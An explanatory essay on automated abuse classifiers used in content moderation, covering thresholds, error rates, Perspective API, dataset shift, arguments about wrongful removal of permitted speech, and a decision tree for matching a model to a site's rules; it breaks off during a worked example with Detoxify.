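# Automated harassment detection and censorship: what to establish before a classifier removes speech

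## How an abuse classifier turns a comment into a removal

An abuse classifier is a program that scores or labels text as harassing, hateful, toxic or otherwise abusive. News sites, social media platforms, game companies and forum hosts use these programs for content moderation, which means enforcing their rules on what people post. The classifier only produces a score, and the people who run the site decide beforehand what their software will do with a high-scoring comment, such as delete it.

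Sites usually use a classifier because of the volume of comments. A hypothetical news site might receive 100,000 comments a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are harassing under its own rules. At ten seconds a comment, moderators would need about 278 hours, or about 35 eight-hour shifts, to review one day's comments. Human moderation without a classifier can also leave much abuse unanswered. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon estimated in *Ex Machina* (2016) that only about 18% of personal attacks on English Wikipedia in 2015 were followed by a warning or a block within a week.

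### From text to score

Suppose a reader of the invented site writes under an article about a library: "Only an idiot would close that library, and the mayor just did." The site's rules forbid harassment but let readers be rude about politicians' decisions, so they allow this comment. The site's software sends the text to the classifier.

Some moderation software only compares uploads with a database of known material, which works for copies of a banned video. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish this matching from prediction by machine learning. Harassment mostly calls for prediction, because people keep writing new insults. The first documented abuse detection system dates from 1997. Its author, Ellen Spertus, wrote 47 linguistic rules by hand, and the system caught 64% of the abusive messages in its test set (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, *Tackling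 Online Abuse*, 2019).

Most later classifiers are supervised, meaning that they learn from examples people have labelled. Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, gathered 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's conduct, and asked at least ten crowd workers whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. Their program then cut every comment into runs of one to five characters. In the simpler of the two kinds of model they tried, each run has a weight. To score a comment, the model adds up the weights of its runs and converts the total, z, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights until the scores are as close as possible to the workers' labels. Runs that appear often in insults and seldom elsewhere end up with high weights. Because "idiot" and "idi0t" share several runs, a disguised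 spelling gets past the model less easily than it gets past a list of banned words.

Each comment's label was the share of workers who saw an attack, so if seven out of ten did, the label was 0.7. Models trained on these shares did better than models trained on the majority vote, even at predicting the majority vote. The best of the simpler models matched the verdict of ten workers slightly better than the pooled judgements of three other workers did.

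A score from this kind of model predicts the share of raters who would call the comment an attack. It does not measure how vicious the comment is, and it reflects a site's rules only if the raters were applying them.

A language model can instead be given written rules. The operator puts the rule and the comment in the prompt, and the model returns a verdict or a score. Changing the rule then means rewriting a paragraph instead of labelling thousands of new examples. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two freely downloadable models, work this way. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition.

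### From score to action

Suppose the library comment scores 0.86, mostly because of the word "idiot". The outcome depends on the threshold, the score above which the software flags a comment or acts on it. TSPA, the professional association for people who enforce platforms' rules, gives an example with two thresholds, in which the software removes anything above 0.99 and sends anything from 0.8 to 0.99 to a human reviewer. Under that scheme, the comment would go to a moderator, who would presumably let it through. A site that used the same classifier but automatically removed anything above 0.8 would delete it.

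Besides removing a comment or sending it to review, a site can downrank it, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people, or warn its author. Coral, a commenting system that many newspapers use, combined a warning with a hold. Its *Toxic Comments* describes the default setting, in which an author whose comment scores above 0.8 sees a notice that it may be toxic and gets a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software keeps it off the page until a moderator decides.

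The *Southeast Missourian*, a small American newspaper, sorted comments into three bands by their classifier scores. Comments in the lowest band went straight online, and those in the highest waited for a moderator. In the middle band, the author got a message about civility, and the comment went online before a moderator reviewed it. The paper said its moderators removed few of these middle comments, which suggests that most met its standards. If the software had deleted them automatically, nobody at the paper would have had reason to notice that most were probably acceptable.

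Holding a comment is milder than deleting it, but readers cannot see it during the hold, and a reply that appears two days late in a news thread may go unread. Some sites also set a low threshold and publish everything that scores below it without human review, as Rieder and Skop (2021) note in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Moderators on these sites may not see low-scoring abuse until a reader complains.

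### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag a comment that the rules allow, which statisticians call a false positive. If the site acts on the flag and takes the comment down or hides it, the result is a wrongful removal. The classifier can also pass over a comment that the rules forbid, a false negative, and the site is left with missed abuse. Suppose that a moderator checks twenty comments by hand and compares the verdicts with the classifier's flags:

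| | Breaks the rule | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 (abuse caught) | 2 (wrongful removals, if the site acts) |
| Not flagged | 1 (missed abuse) | 14 (rightly left alone) |

Four of the twenty comments break the rule, so the prevalence, the share of all text that breaks it, is 20%. The classifier flagged five comments, and three of those break the rule, so its precision is 60%. It caught three of the four abusive comments, which makes its recall 75%. It also flagged two of the sixteen permitted comments, a false positive rate of 12.5%.

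Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because the same two wrongly flagged comments worsen both. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, so a moderator can use it to judge how far to trust a flag. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that get flagged, which is how likely the software is to flag an ordinary commenter's acceptable post. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 85% here, but it is of little use because a program that never flagged anything would score 80%.

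Wulczyn and colleagues report values for all four measures. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, about 0.9% were personal attacks. At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier had a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 0.0034. At those rates, 10,000 comments would include about 90 attacks. The classifier would catch about 57 of them, miss 33, and wrongly flag about 34 harmless comments. More than a third of its flags would be wrong, even with a false positive rate of about a third of one percent, because attacks are so rare.

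They had chosen 0.425 for research, because the two kinds of error roughly cancel out at that threshold, which helps a researcher estimate how many attacks Wikipedia has. Someone who wants to delete comments has different needs. Raising the threshold usually reduces wrongful removals but misses more abuse, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate attacks from other comments.

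### Perspective API

The best-known abuse classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sent it a comment through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) and got back a score between 0 and 1. According to Rieder and Skop, the project began after a Jigsaw team met women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. The team's early research was the Wikipedia study, done with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the encyclopedia.

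Jigsaw released the tool on 23 February 2017. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) reported that *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and Wikipedia were testing it, and Fortune (2017) added that the *Times* and Wikipedia had already worked with it for months. The *Times* had a practical motive, since careful moderation took so much time that in 2016 it could open only about 10% of its articles to comments, according to Google's case study *New York Times*.

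The main score was for "toxicity", with separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of the discussion. This is not the same as breaking a given site's rules. A site also cannot treat the score as the probability that a comment breaks its rules unless the score is calibrated, so that about 80% of comments scored 0.8 are violations. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mixture unlike that of real comment sections.

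By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). Its users included the *Times*, *Le Monde*, *El País* and two companies that run comment sections for other publishers, Coral and OpenWeb. Jigsaw reported that in a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after a warning. It also reported that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, cut its human moderation by 60%, and that the *Times* opened about a third more articles to comments. The additional articles open to comments are a gain for speech that critics of these tools have to count. But the announcement gives no figure for comments that broke no rules and that any of these sites still held back or deleted because of a score.

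On its early project page, Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, said it did not recommend automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, or to give authors a second opinion on their own words. Lucas Dixon, a lead engineer on the project and co-author of the Wikipedia study, told an interviewer in 2017, "We don't think the quality is good enough" (quoted in XYZ's *Machine Learning Harassment*). Rieder and Skop found that Jigsaw's later documentation still listed fully automated moderation as a use to avoid, along with attaching scores to users' profiles as a judgement of character.

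The developer's advice evidently does not bind the customers who set the thresholds, and they have not always followed it. FACEIT, a large European gaming platform, used the toxicity score to issue warnings or bans, and a human moderator reviewed the case only if the player appealed. Jigsaw presented this as a success, citing a 20% fall in toxic messages.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and the company offers no direct help with migration. Staff at Discourse, whose forum software had a Perspective plugin, have told users to switch to something else. Much of what researchers learned about Perspective will stay relevant after the closure, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published. According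 to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify also inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### What counts as censorship

When Perspective came out, The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* (2017) noted that some people criticised such efforts as censorship. Here, censorship means a state suppressing speech that the law allows, or a site acting on its own account to suppress speech that its own rules allow, whether or not anyone intends it. This is broader than the sense some people prefer, which covers only states, on the view that a newspaper which declines to print a letter is using its own freedom and not taking away anyone else's.

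By this definition, a site is not censoring when it deletes harassment under a rule against harassment, but it is censoring when it deletes the comment about the library, even though nobody at the site wanted that comment gone. EFF, an American digital rights group, describes another case that fits the definition, in which automated systems repeatedly misclassified LGBTQ+ posts as adult material.

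Under this definition, a site that applies a harsh or foolish rule to the letter does not censor, and some readers will find that too lenient. But the definition makes censorship measurable, because a moderator can check a removed comment against a written rule, while no count of comments can settle whether the rule is a good one. The definition also leaves room for the fact that people can lose their voice online when a site misses abuse, even though it has removed nothing. Rieder and Skop observe that moderation looks exclusionary to someone who sees it as censorship, and inclusionary to someone who has in mind the people whom harassment silences when nobody steps in.

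## The argument that an untested classifier suppresses legitimate speech

When the invented news site deletes the comment about the library, nobody who works there has decided that it should go. Critics of automated moderation argue that this happens wherever people act on a classifier they have not tested in their own setting, and that those people cannot say how often it happens. Their argument runs like this:

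1. Developers measure a classifier's error rates on particular texts, against labels that particular people gave those texts.
2. The rates need not hold for other texts, at another prevalence or under other rules.
3. An operator who has not tested the classifier in the place of use does not know how far they hold there.
4. When the operator's software acts on a flag, it takes somebody's words out of the discussion.
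5. So the operator removes permitted speech at an unknown rate, and from unknown people.

The four premises and the conclusion are empirical, since someone could check each of them. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the rate at which an untested classifier removes legitimate speech is unknown and may be low.

To conclude that the operator *should not* act on the classifier, critics also need the moral premise that people with the power to remove others' speech owe them a reasonable effort to find out how often they would remove it by mistake. What counts as reasonable depends on what the software does with a flag. If it only sorts comments for a moderator to read, it removes nothing and the argument hardly applies. If it deletes comments with no human involved, the operator owes the commenters much more.

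### Where the argument comes from

Duarte, Llansó and Loup (2018) made an influential version of the argument in *Mixed Messages?*. Policymakers were calling on social media companies to find and take down hate speech and harassment, and the paper was meant to help researchers and technical experts explain to them what automated tools could and could not do. Its authors warned that without safeguards the tools could lead to "overbroad censorship and biased enforcement". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the advocacy group that published the report, lists five limitations of the tools:

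- They work best in the domain that developers trained them for.
- They risk censoring groups that already face discrimination more than others.
- They need a clear definition of the speech to be found, which policy debates seldom supply.
- Their accuracy, and the agreement among the people who label their data, are too low for decisions with serious consequences.
- People can easily evade them.

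The same authors pointed out that many studies reported accuracy of around 80%, which means that one decision in five is wrong. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) repeat this calculation in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of the field from a human rights perspective. It is a good reason for caution, but the critics' error rate also need not hold on a news site, because research datasets usually contain far more abuse than a comment section does.

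This argument does not have to mean switching the classifiers off. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 public datasets for training abuse classifiers. Despite the many flaws they knew of in such data, they concluded that the task was to make the systems fair and accurate and to use them responsibly, "rather than to try stop their use altogether".

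Kiritchenko and colleagues make a similar argument. They treat free speech and equal dignity as two rights that conflict in this field, and they consider it a safety risk when a classifier's training data doesn't match the setting where it is used. They also describe ways to act on a score without deleting anything. For example, software could quarantine a suspect message and warn the recipient, who then decides whether to read it. A wrong flag does much less harm this way because the sender's speech is not removed.

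### How two settings can differ

Let *x* be a text, and let *y* be 1 if the text breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. P(x) describes which texts turn up and how often. P(y) describes how common violations are, so P(y = 1) is the prevalence. P(y given x) is the probability that a particular text breaks the rule. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines three simple ways the setting where a model is used can differ from the one where it was trained.

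In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given text, P(y given x), stays the same. Suppose developers trained a harassment classifier on arguments between Wikipedia editors, and a news site runs it on comments on its football pages. A reader writes, "our defence got murdered on Saturday". Raters in both places would call this harmless, but the training data contained few sentences like it, and the model may have learned to give "murdered" a high weight because the word appeared in real threats.

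*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes how an operator can detect this kind of change without labelling anything. The operator trains a second classifier to tell training texts from texts on the site. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the two sets are alike. Otherwise, its scores show which training texts most resemble the site's, and a developer can retrain the abuse classifier with more weight on those. This correction fails for kinds of text that the training data lacks, and a customer who has never seen the training data cannot make it.

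In prior shift, the prevalence of harassment, P(y), changes but P(x given y) stays the same, so harassing and acceptable comments each look the way they did before. Recall and the false positive rate then carry over to the new setting, but precision, the share of flags that are right, does not. If a classifier catches 80% of harassing comments and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, about 98% of its flags are right on a test set where half of the comments are harassing. On the invented site, it would catch 400 of the 500 harassing comments each day and wrongly flag 1,990 of the other 99,500, so only about 17% of its flags would be right.

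In this case too the operator can learn something without labels. If *f* is the share of comments that the classifier flags, *r* its recall and *q* its false positive rate, then

prevalence = (f − q) / (r − q).

The classifier flags 2,390 of the site's 100,000 comments, so *f* is 0.0239, and the formula gives 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.005, which is the correct 0.5%. The calculation relies on *r* and *q* being the same on the site as in the developer's test, and an operator who has not tested the classifier does not know whether they are.

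In concept shift, P(x) stays the same but P(y given x) changes. People who label comments for personal attacks might well mark the library comment as one, while the news site's rules allow it, so the correct label for the same text depends on the site. A site can cause this kind of shift just by being more tolerant, because moving the cut-off for what counts as a positive case changes the concept, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. Communities can also differ without written rules. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* gives the example of "liking" a great many of another person's pictures, which may be seen as harassment on one platform and mean something else on another.

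### Why a difference in rules stays hidden

Two newspapers might receive the same 100,000 comments a day, including 1,000 that insult politicians, and use a classifier that flags 700 of those insults. The flags are correct at the first newspaper, which forbids such insults, but the second allows them and would wrongly remove 700 comments a day if it deleted what the classifier flagged.

The texts, the scores and the number of flags are the same at both newspapers, so any statistic an operator calculates from them will also be the same. The operator can find the difference only if somebody who knows the newspaper's rules reads some of the comments and labels each one as allowed or not. Kouw and Loog explain that estimating P(y given x) requires observing texts and verdicts together, so a model cannot be adapted to concept shift without labels from the new setting. The textbook chapter gives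 an extreme example in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats. The pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from them.

An editor could not detect this problem from the prevalence formula either. Suppose the second newspaper has 500 comments a day that break its rules, and the classifier catches 400 of them. It also flags the 700 permitted insults and 2% of the remaining 98,500 comments, for a total of 3,070 flags. Applying the formula to that total gives an estimate of about 1,370 harassing comments a day. An editor who trusted this estimate would think the site had nearly three times as much harassment as it does, and might lower the threshold.

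Moving a classifier to a new setting usually changes several things at once. A news site that adopts a classifier trained on Wikipedia has different topics, a different prevalence of harassment and its own rules. Even if the operator detects that the texts have changed, they still don't know how the error rates have changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis on this problem, states that it is impossible to judge a model's performance without labels unless one makes further assumptions.

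### How far error rates move in practice

Error rates could differ in theory and still be stable enough in practice. The evidence suggests that they often are not.

For *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one hate speech dataset at a time and tested it on others. They measured performance in macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for hateful texts and one for the rest, then averages the two. A perfect classifier scores 1. DistilBERT scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on. After training on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored 0.43 on texts that people had written to fool classifiers and 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases. Those two test sets are hard on purpose, so the drop might be smaller on a real site. The datasets also differ in their texts,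 definitions and annotators, and the researchers say they cannot attribute the drop to the definitions alone.

This can happen even within one language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one English dataset and tested it on another that had English, French and Arabic parts. The drop in performance on the English part had to come from differences between the datasets, since the language was the same. The researchers attributed any further drop on the French or Arabic part to language. The differences between the datasets had a far larger effect than language. Some of that effect probably came from labelling, because the researchers had to combine two labelling schemes and counted everything in the second dataset not marked "normal" as offensive. Still, an operator in the same position would have a model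 trained on a definition of "offensive" that did not match the site's. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier work on four English datasets in which the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points of macro-F1.

Some classifiers do transfer well. The DistilBERT model that learned from the texts written to fool classifiers scored 0.845 on HateCheck, perhaps because people made both datasets to probe classifiers. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), a model trained to find violent content did only slightly worse when the researchers moved it between a YouTube dataset and one gathered from three platforms, though the second had just 484 posts. These results show that classifiers do not always fail on data from a new source, but they are little help to an operator deciding whether to trust a particular one. Drops of 2 and 54 points both occur, and the operator does not know in advance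 which to expect.

Recent general-purpose models do better, but their results also vary with the setting. Paschalides and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the definition that belonged to each dataset. It scored 0.98 on HateCheck and 0.68 on the YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments. On a dataset that separates hate speech from language that is only offensive, it labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. A site that bans hate speech but allows offensive language would lose many permitted posts if it deleted everything the model labelled as hate. The dataset's creators never spelled out their definition, so some of these mistakes may be disagreements about when offensive language becomes hate speech.

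Companies that sell classifiers do not necessarily supply the information an operator lacks. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of five commercial moderation services. Customers of such services cannot inspect the underlying model. The researchers asked the providers for better guidance on setting thresholds and more openness about the limits of their products.

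### Harassment also silences people

The most serious objection is that leaving harassment up also fails to protect speech, because harassment drives people away. Kiritchenko and colleagues frame this as a matter of rights, arguing that protecting people's equality and dignity helps make free speech available to everybody, since threats and abuse can silence members of minorities. They cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which more than 40% of American adults said they had been harassed online, and 18% reported severe forms such as physical threats or sexual harassment. They also mention the game developer Zoe Quinn, who had to leave home during Gamergate after someone posted her address.

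The survey figures measure how many people face harassment, but not how many stop writing because of it. The second number is hard to estimate because a moderator can count deleted comments but not the ones people decided against posting. Still, if only a small share of those 40% stopped writing, the loss would be large. An operator who switches off a classifier out of respect for free speech may therefore lose more speech than the classifier would have removed.

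This shows that doing nothing allows harm, but not that an untested classifier reduces it, because an operator who has not measured wrongful removals has usually not measured missed abuse either. The classifier may also remove posts by people who are responding to abuse. The audit in *Lost in Moderation* found that commercial services wrongly flag counter-speech, including replies that use some of the same language as the abuse they challenge. A woman who quotes an insult to answer it could lose her reply while the insult stays up. The same paper cites research in which the wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms, so wrongful removal can silence people, as missed abuse can.

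An operator who knows the classifier's error rates can at least compare how much harassment and how much permitted speech it would remove. On the invented site, it would remove 400 harassing comments and 1,990 permitted ones each day. People who care about both rights could disagree about whether a less lopsided ratio was acceptable, but they would need the error rates to debate it.

### Human moderators make mistakes too

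Defenders of classifiers can fairly complain that critics compare the software with a perfect moderator. Researchers have documented bias in human moderators as well as in software. People also often disagree about what is toxic, so some apparent classifier errors are cases with no agreed answer. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a study in which researchers adjusted standard test sets to allow for this disagreement. Models that had looked nearly perfect then scored 0.73 at classifying toxicity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

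So the classifier should be compared with the moderators who would otherwise do the work. If a test showed that it wrongly removed fewer comments than they did and caught as much abuse, it would be odd to insist on using moderators, especially as the work can damage their mental health. But this objection can justify using the classifier only after both have been tested.

A classifier's errors also spread further than a moderator's. A moderator with a strange idea of what counts as an insult affects only the comments he or she reads, and a colleague may notice. A classifier makes the same mistake on every comment of the same kind, on every site that uses it with the same settings. This repetition makes its mistakes easier to find, but they do more damage if nobody looks for them.

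### A private site may set its own rules

A newspaper has no duty to publish every comment. It can ban swearing, politics or puns, and some people conclude that it can also let a classifier decide which comments to publish.

The argument is compatible with the newspaper's right to choose its rules. It applies only when the newspaper removes comments that those rules allow. The rules set out what readers may write, and some readers spend time on a comment because they trust them. A newspaper that deletes the library comment has broken its promise to readers, whatever rights it has.

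The owner could avoid this by changing the rule to "we delete whatever scores above 0.8". No removal would then be wrongful in this sense, but readers could not tell beforehand what the rule forbids, and the owner could not explain it to them. That may be tolerable on a hobby forum, where people who dislike it can go elsewhere, but it is much less so on a platform that hosts a large part of public debate. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite the view that social media companies' mostly unchecked power over content may endanger free speech more than government intervention would.

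### Waiting for a test leaves people unprotected

Testing takes time, and a classifier deployed next month doesn't help people who are being harassed today. If the standard of proof were high enough, no site would ever meet it.

A first test can be small, though. At ten seconds a comment, one moderator could label 2,880 randomly chosen comments in an eight-hour day. On the invented site, only about 14 of them would be harassing, too few to estimate recall well. But if the classifier wrongly flags 2% of permitted comments, the sample would contain nearly 60 of these errors, enough to show that automatic deletion would be a mistake.

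Paschalides and colleagues think a strong off-the-shelf model is a reasonable starting point for a platform without its own labelled data, provided the platform validates it on a sample labelled under its own policy. Until it has done so, the platform can use the scores for triage, so that moderators see the likely threats first. This gives targets some protection from the first day, and no comment disappears without a human decision.

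The objection is strongest for a small site that comes under a mass attack at night, when no moderator is awake. Holding high-scoring comments until morning seems defensible in that case, even with an untested classifier, because a wrong hold does limited damage and someone will correct it. The case for deleting the comments permanently is much weaker.

### Deliberate use

A government or platform owner could also deliberately choose a classifier because it flags too much. If a "toxicity" model scores angry criticism of a minister as highly as abuse, someone who wants to remove the criticism can deploy the model with a low threshold and describe the result as a campaign against harassment. Kiritchenko and colleagues warn that governments could use this kind of software for censorship and surveillance. They ask researchers to consider whether their systems might silence political dissidents,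 and they note that platforms can sell their influence over public opinion to political parties or governments.

Outsiders may be unable to tell careless suppression from deliberate suppression. Twitter users noticed that searches for hashtags such as #gay and #bisexual returned far fewer results than they should have, and some suspected censorship. According to New America, Twitter said an outdated algorithm had mistaken the posts for potentially offensive ones. In another case, activists and journalists in the Middle East said that Facebook's software had removed their accounts because it misread their posts as promoting terrorism. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that Facebook acknowledged that it needed review by a moderator who knew the region and its language. Both companies described an error, and the people affected had little means of checking that explanation.

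How an operator responds after learning that its classifier removes permitted criticism is better evidence of intent, because a careless operator has a reason to fix the error, while one who wanted the critics gone has a reason to leave it. For the same reason, a private test can inform an operator who did not know about the error, but it does nothing to restrain one who knew and approved. To restrain that operator, outsiders need to see the error rates or measure them themselves.

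Even published error rates would not expose an owner who suppresses speech by changing the rules. If a platform forbids "disrespect towards public officials", its classifier can delete criticism of a minister with perfect accuracy. A test would count none of these deletions as wrongful, because they follow the platform's rule.

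## Checking that the model detects what the rules forbid

An assessment starts with written rules precise enough to judge a comment by, because nobody can count wrongful removals without them. The operator then compares the rules with the model's construct, the concept its developers built it to measure. This comparison needs no data, so it can rule out a model before anybody labels a comment.

### Writing the rule down

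*Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms* (Arora, Nakov and colleagues, 2021) compared the terms and conditions of 42 platforms, from Facebook to forums about health and investing, with research on detecting harmful content. It found that each platform defines harm in its own way. Facebook, Twitter, Google and Apple treated hate speech and harassment separately, while Amazon covered both only implicitly, in its terms on threats. Researchers had studied how to detect hate speech far more than any other harmful language. A site that wants a model for harassment is therefore likely to find many built for something else.

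A rule that only says "no harassment" is too short to compare with anything. Suppose the invented news site replaces it with this:

> Do not threaten anyone. Do not insult other readers, our staff or private individuals. Do not keep contacting someone who has asked you to stop. You may be rude about our articles and about politicians and their decisions, and you may quote abuse to answer it.

This rule has clauses on threats, insults and pursuit, and some exceptions. The library comment, which calls the mayor an idiot, falls under the exception for politicians.

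A written rule should also specify how to treat unclear cases. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) includes such a rule in its instructions for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that scored politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. A tweet that criticises policies, parties or performance gets a 0 if it contains no insults, contempt, profanity or similar attacks. An unclear tweet also gets a 0, and the model must ignore whether the tweet's claims are true. A news site could adopt the same default and leave a comment up when its meaning is unclear.

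### Four constructs and one comment

Suppose a reader writes under a column by a journalist called Helen: "Still writing this crap, Helen?" People often use "toxic", "offensive", "hateful" and "harassing" as if they meant the same thing, but common definitions of the four give different results here. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, collected definitions of the first three. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, give one for cyberbullying, which is close to harassment. In short form:

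| Construct | Definition | Does the comment fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion | It is rude, but it may drive nobody away |
| Offensive | Hurtful, derogatory or obscene, from one person to another | Yes |
| Hateful | Expresses hatred of a group, or is meant to humiliate or insult its members | No |
| Harassing | Intentionally harasses, threatens, humiliates or targets someone | It depends on what else the reader has sent her, and why |

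These categories can differ widely. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Davidson and colleagues in which raters considered only about 5% of content with offensive language to be hate speech.

### What a single comment leaves out

Harassment is the hardest of the four to detect because much of the evidence lies outside the comment. If a reader asks Helen once whether she is still writing this crap, the site's rule allows the comment as rudeness about an article. If he has posted the same words under her last forty columns and she has asked him to stop, the pursuit clause forbids it. If he is a friend of hers making a joke, nobody should remove it. A classifier that receives only the text gives all three comments the same score.

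Harassment can also be polite. The same reader might write, "Good morning, Helen, I saw you at the station again." A toxicity model would presumably score this near zero, though it may be the most frightening comment she gets that week.

Platforms' rules often mention intent. TikTok's hate speech policy covered content that "intends to or does attack" people for a protected characteristic, and Instagram said it might allow hate speech that someone shares to challenge it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 168 papers on detecting abuse to see which signals of intent the systems used. Sixteen used information about the user, such as past activity or location. Fourteen used linguistic cues, such as dictionaries of abusive words, and ten used data attached to the post, such as hashtags and the number of shares. Only two gave the model a platform's rules, and Wang and colleagues list just six that used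 the surrounding conversation. In 99 of the papers, the researchers mainly compared the performance of different models.

Helen's case requires the neglected signals. An account's history can show a pattern of abuse, and earlier exchanges can show whether two people know each other. In one of the six papers, Ziems and colleagues measured how similar the author's and target's timelines were and how many of the same people the two mentioned.

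Training data often lacks this information too. Of 42 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 20 mentioned intent in the labelling instructions, 15 gave the labellers some context, and 14 had them identify the target. Only three did all of these.

The review ends in early 2024, and a current language model can process a whole thread if the site includes it in the prompt. But the model still has to infer the author's intention, which human readers also find hard. Wang and colleagues note that extra context raises privacy concerns and that labellers may interpret it differently.

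Perspective received only a short text, without its context. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation, so an insult at the end of a long comment would not have affected the score. Detoxify, the open alternative, also scores text without context. Wang and colleagues found that its model flagged a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes.

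### What raters respond to

Even for toxicity, offensiveness and hate, a model's name is weak evidence of what it detects. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with a dataset of 3,481 comments that imitates the training data of three well-known models. The comments were about political news, came from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and were chosen so that about half were likely to be harmful. Five crowd workers read each comment, along with definitions of "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic", and decided which of these applied. A comment got a label if at least three workers chose it.

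The researchers then coded 909 of the comments by hand, recording features such as whom each one was directed at, whether it was sarcastic, and whether it contained an insult or a threat. For the 823 comments directed at a particular person, group or behaviour, they used regression to find which features predicted each label.

Insults, name-calling and the individual raters predicted all three labels. Name-calling, which meant deriding someone with a specific term, raised the odds of each label by 28% to 37%, and insults without such a term raised them by 13% to 15%. The odds ratios for the raters were much larger, between 4.7 and 7.3, but they are on a different scale because they compare five raters who never use a label with five who always do. Still, different people could label the same comment differently.

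The raters were given three definitions but seem to have relied partly on one general idea of a harmful comment. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

The labels still differed enough that substituting one for another would cause errors. Of the 374 comments with at least one label, 99 had all three and 130 had only one. If a site banned hate speech but removed everything the raters called toxic, about 60% of the removed comments would not be hateful by the raters' own labels, and the site would leave up 34 of the 148 comments they labeled hateful. Even a model that reproduced the toxicity labels perfectly would make these mistakes, though the shares would differ on a site with less abuse.

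Even when a model's label and a rule share a name, they may not cover the same speech. Raters labelled one comment hateful that joked about a plan to get opponents of vaccination bitten by vipers. Many hate speech rules would not cover that comment, because they protect people on grounds such as race, religion or disability.

### The decision tree

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues turned their findings into a decision tree for people who want to use an off-the-shelf model. It has eight boxes:

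| Box | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the model's definition specify features of the comment itself? | Box 2 | Box 4 |
| 2 | Does the definition match the concept you want to detect? | Box 6 | Box 3 |
| 3 | Does it match partially? | Box 4 | Reject |
| 4 | Can you adjust the model to fit better? | Box 6 | Box 5 |
| 5 | Is your concept mainly about insults or name-calling? | Box 6, stating the limits | Reject |
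| 6 | Did the labelling task include the definition? | Box 7 | Look elsewhere |
| 7 | Does the definition contain terms open to wide interpretation? | Box 8 | Candidate |
| 8 | Did the labellers get guidance on those terms, or is there evidence of how they read them? | Possible candidate | Look elsewhere |

Since Perspective is about to close, suppose the news site is considering Detoxify, which uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

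The answer at Box 1 is no, because Jigsaw's definition describes a comment's effect on readers and names no feature, such as a threat, that a labeller could find in the text. The site therefore skips Boxes 2 and 3. They would have led to the same result, because toxicity only partially matches the site's rule. A toxicity model is also meant to detect rudeness that the site allows.

At Box 4, the site looks for a way to adjust the model. Jigsaw's data also has separate labels for threats, insults, obscenity and identity hate, so the site could use the threat and insult scores instead of the general toxicity score. This would bring the model closer to the threat and insult clauses. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw gave Perspective's sub-categories only one-sentence definitions and did not explain how they relate to toxicity. An insult score also does not show whether the target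 is a reader or a politician, and no combination of scores provides the history that the pursuit clause requires, so the answer at Box 4 is no for the rule as a whole.

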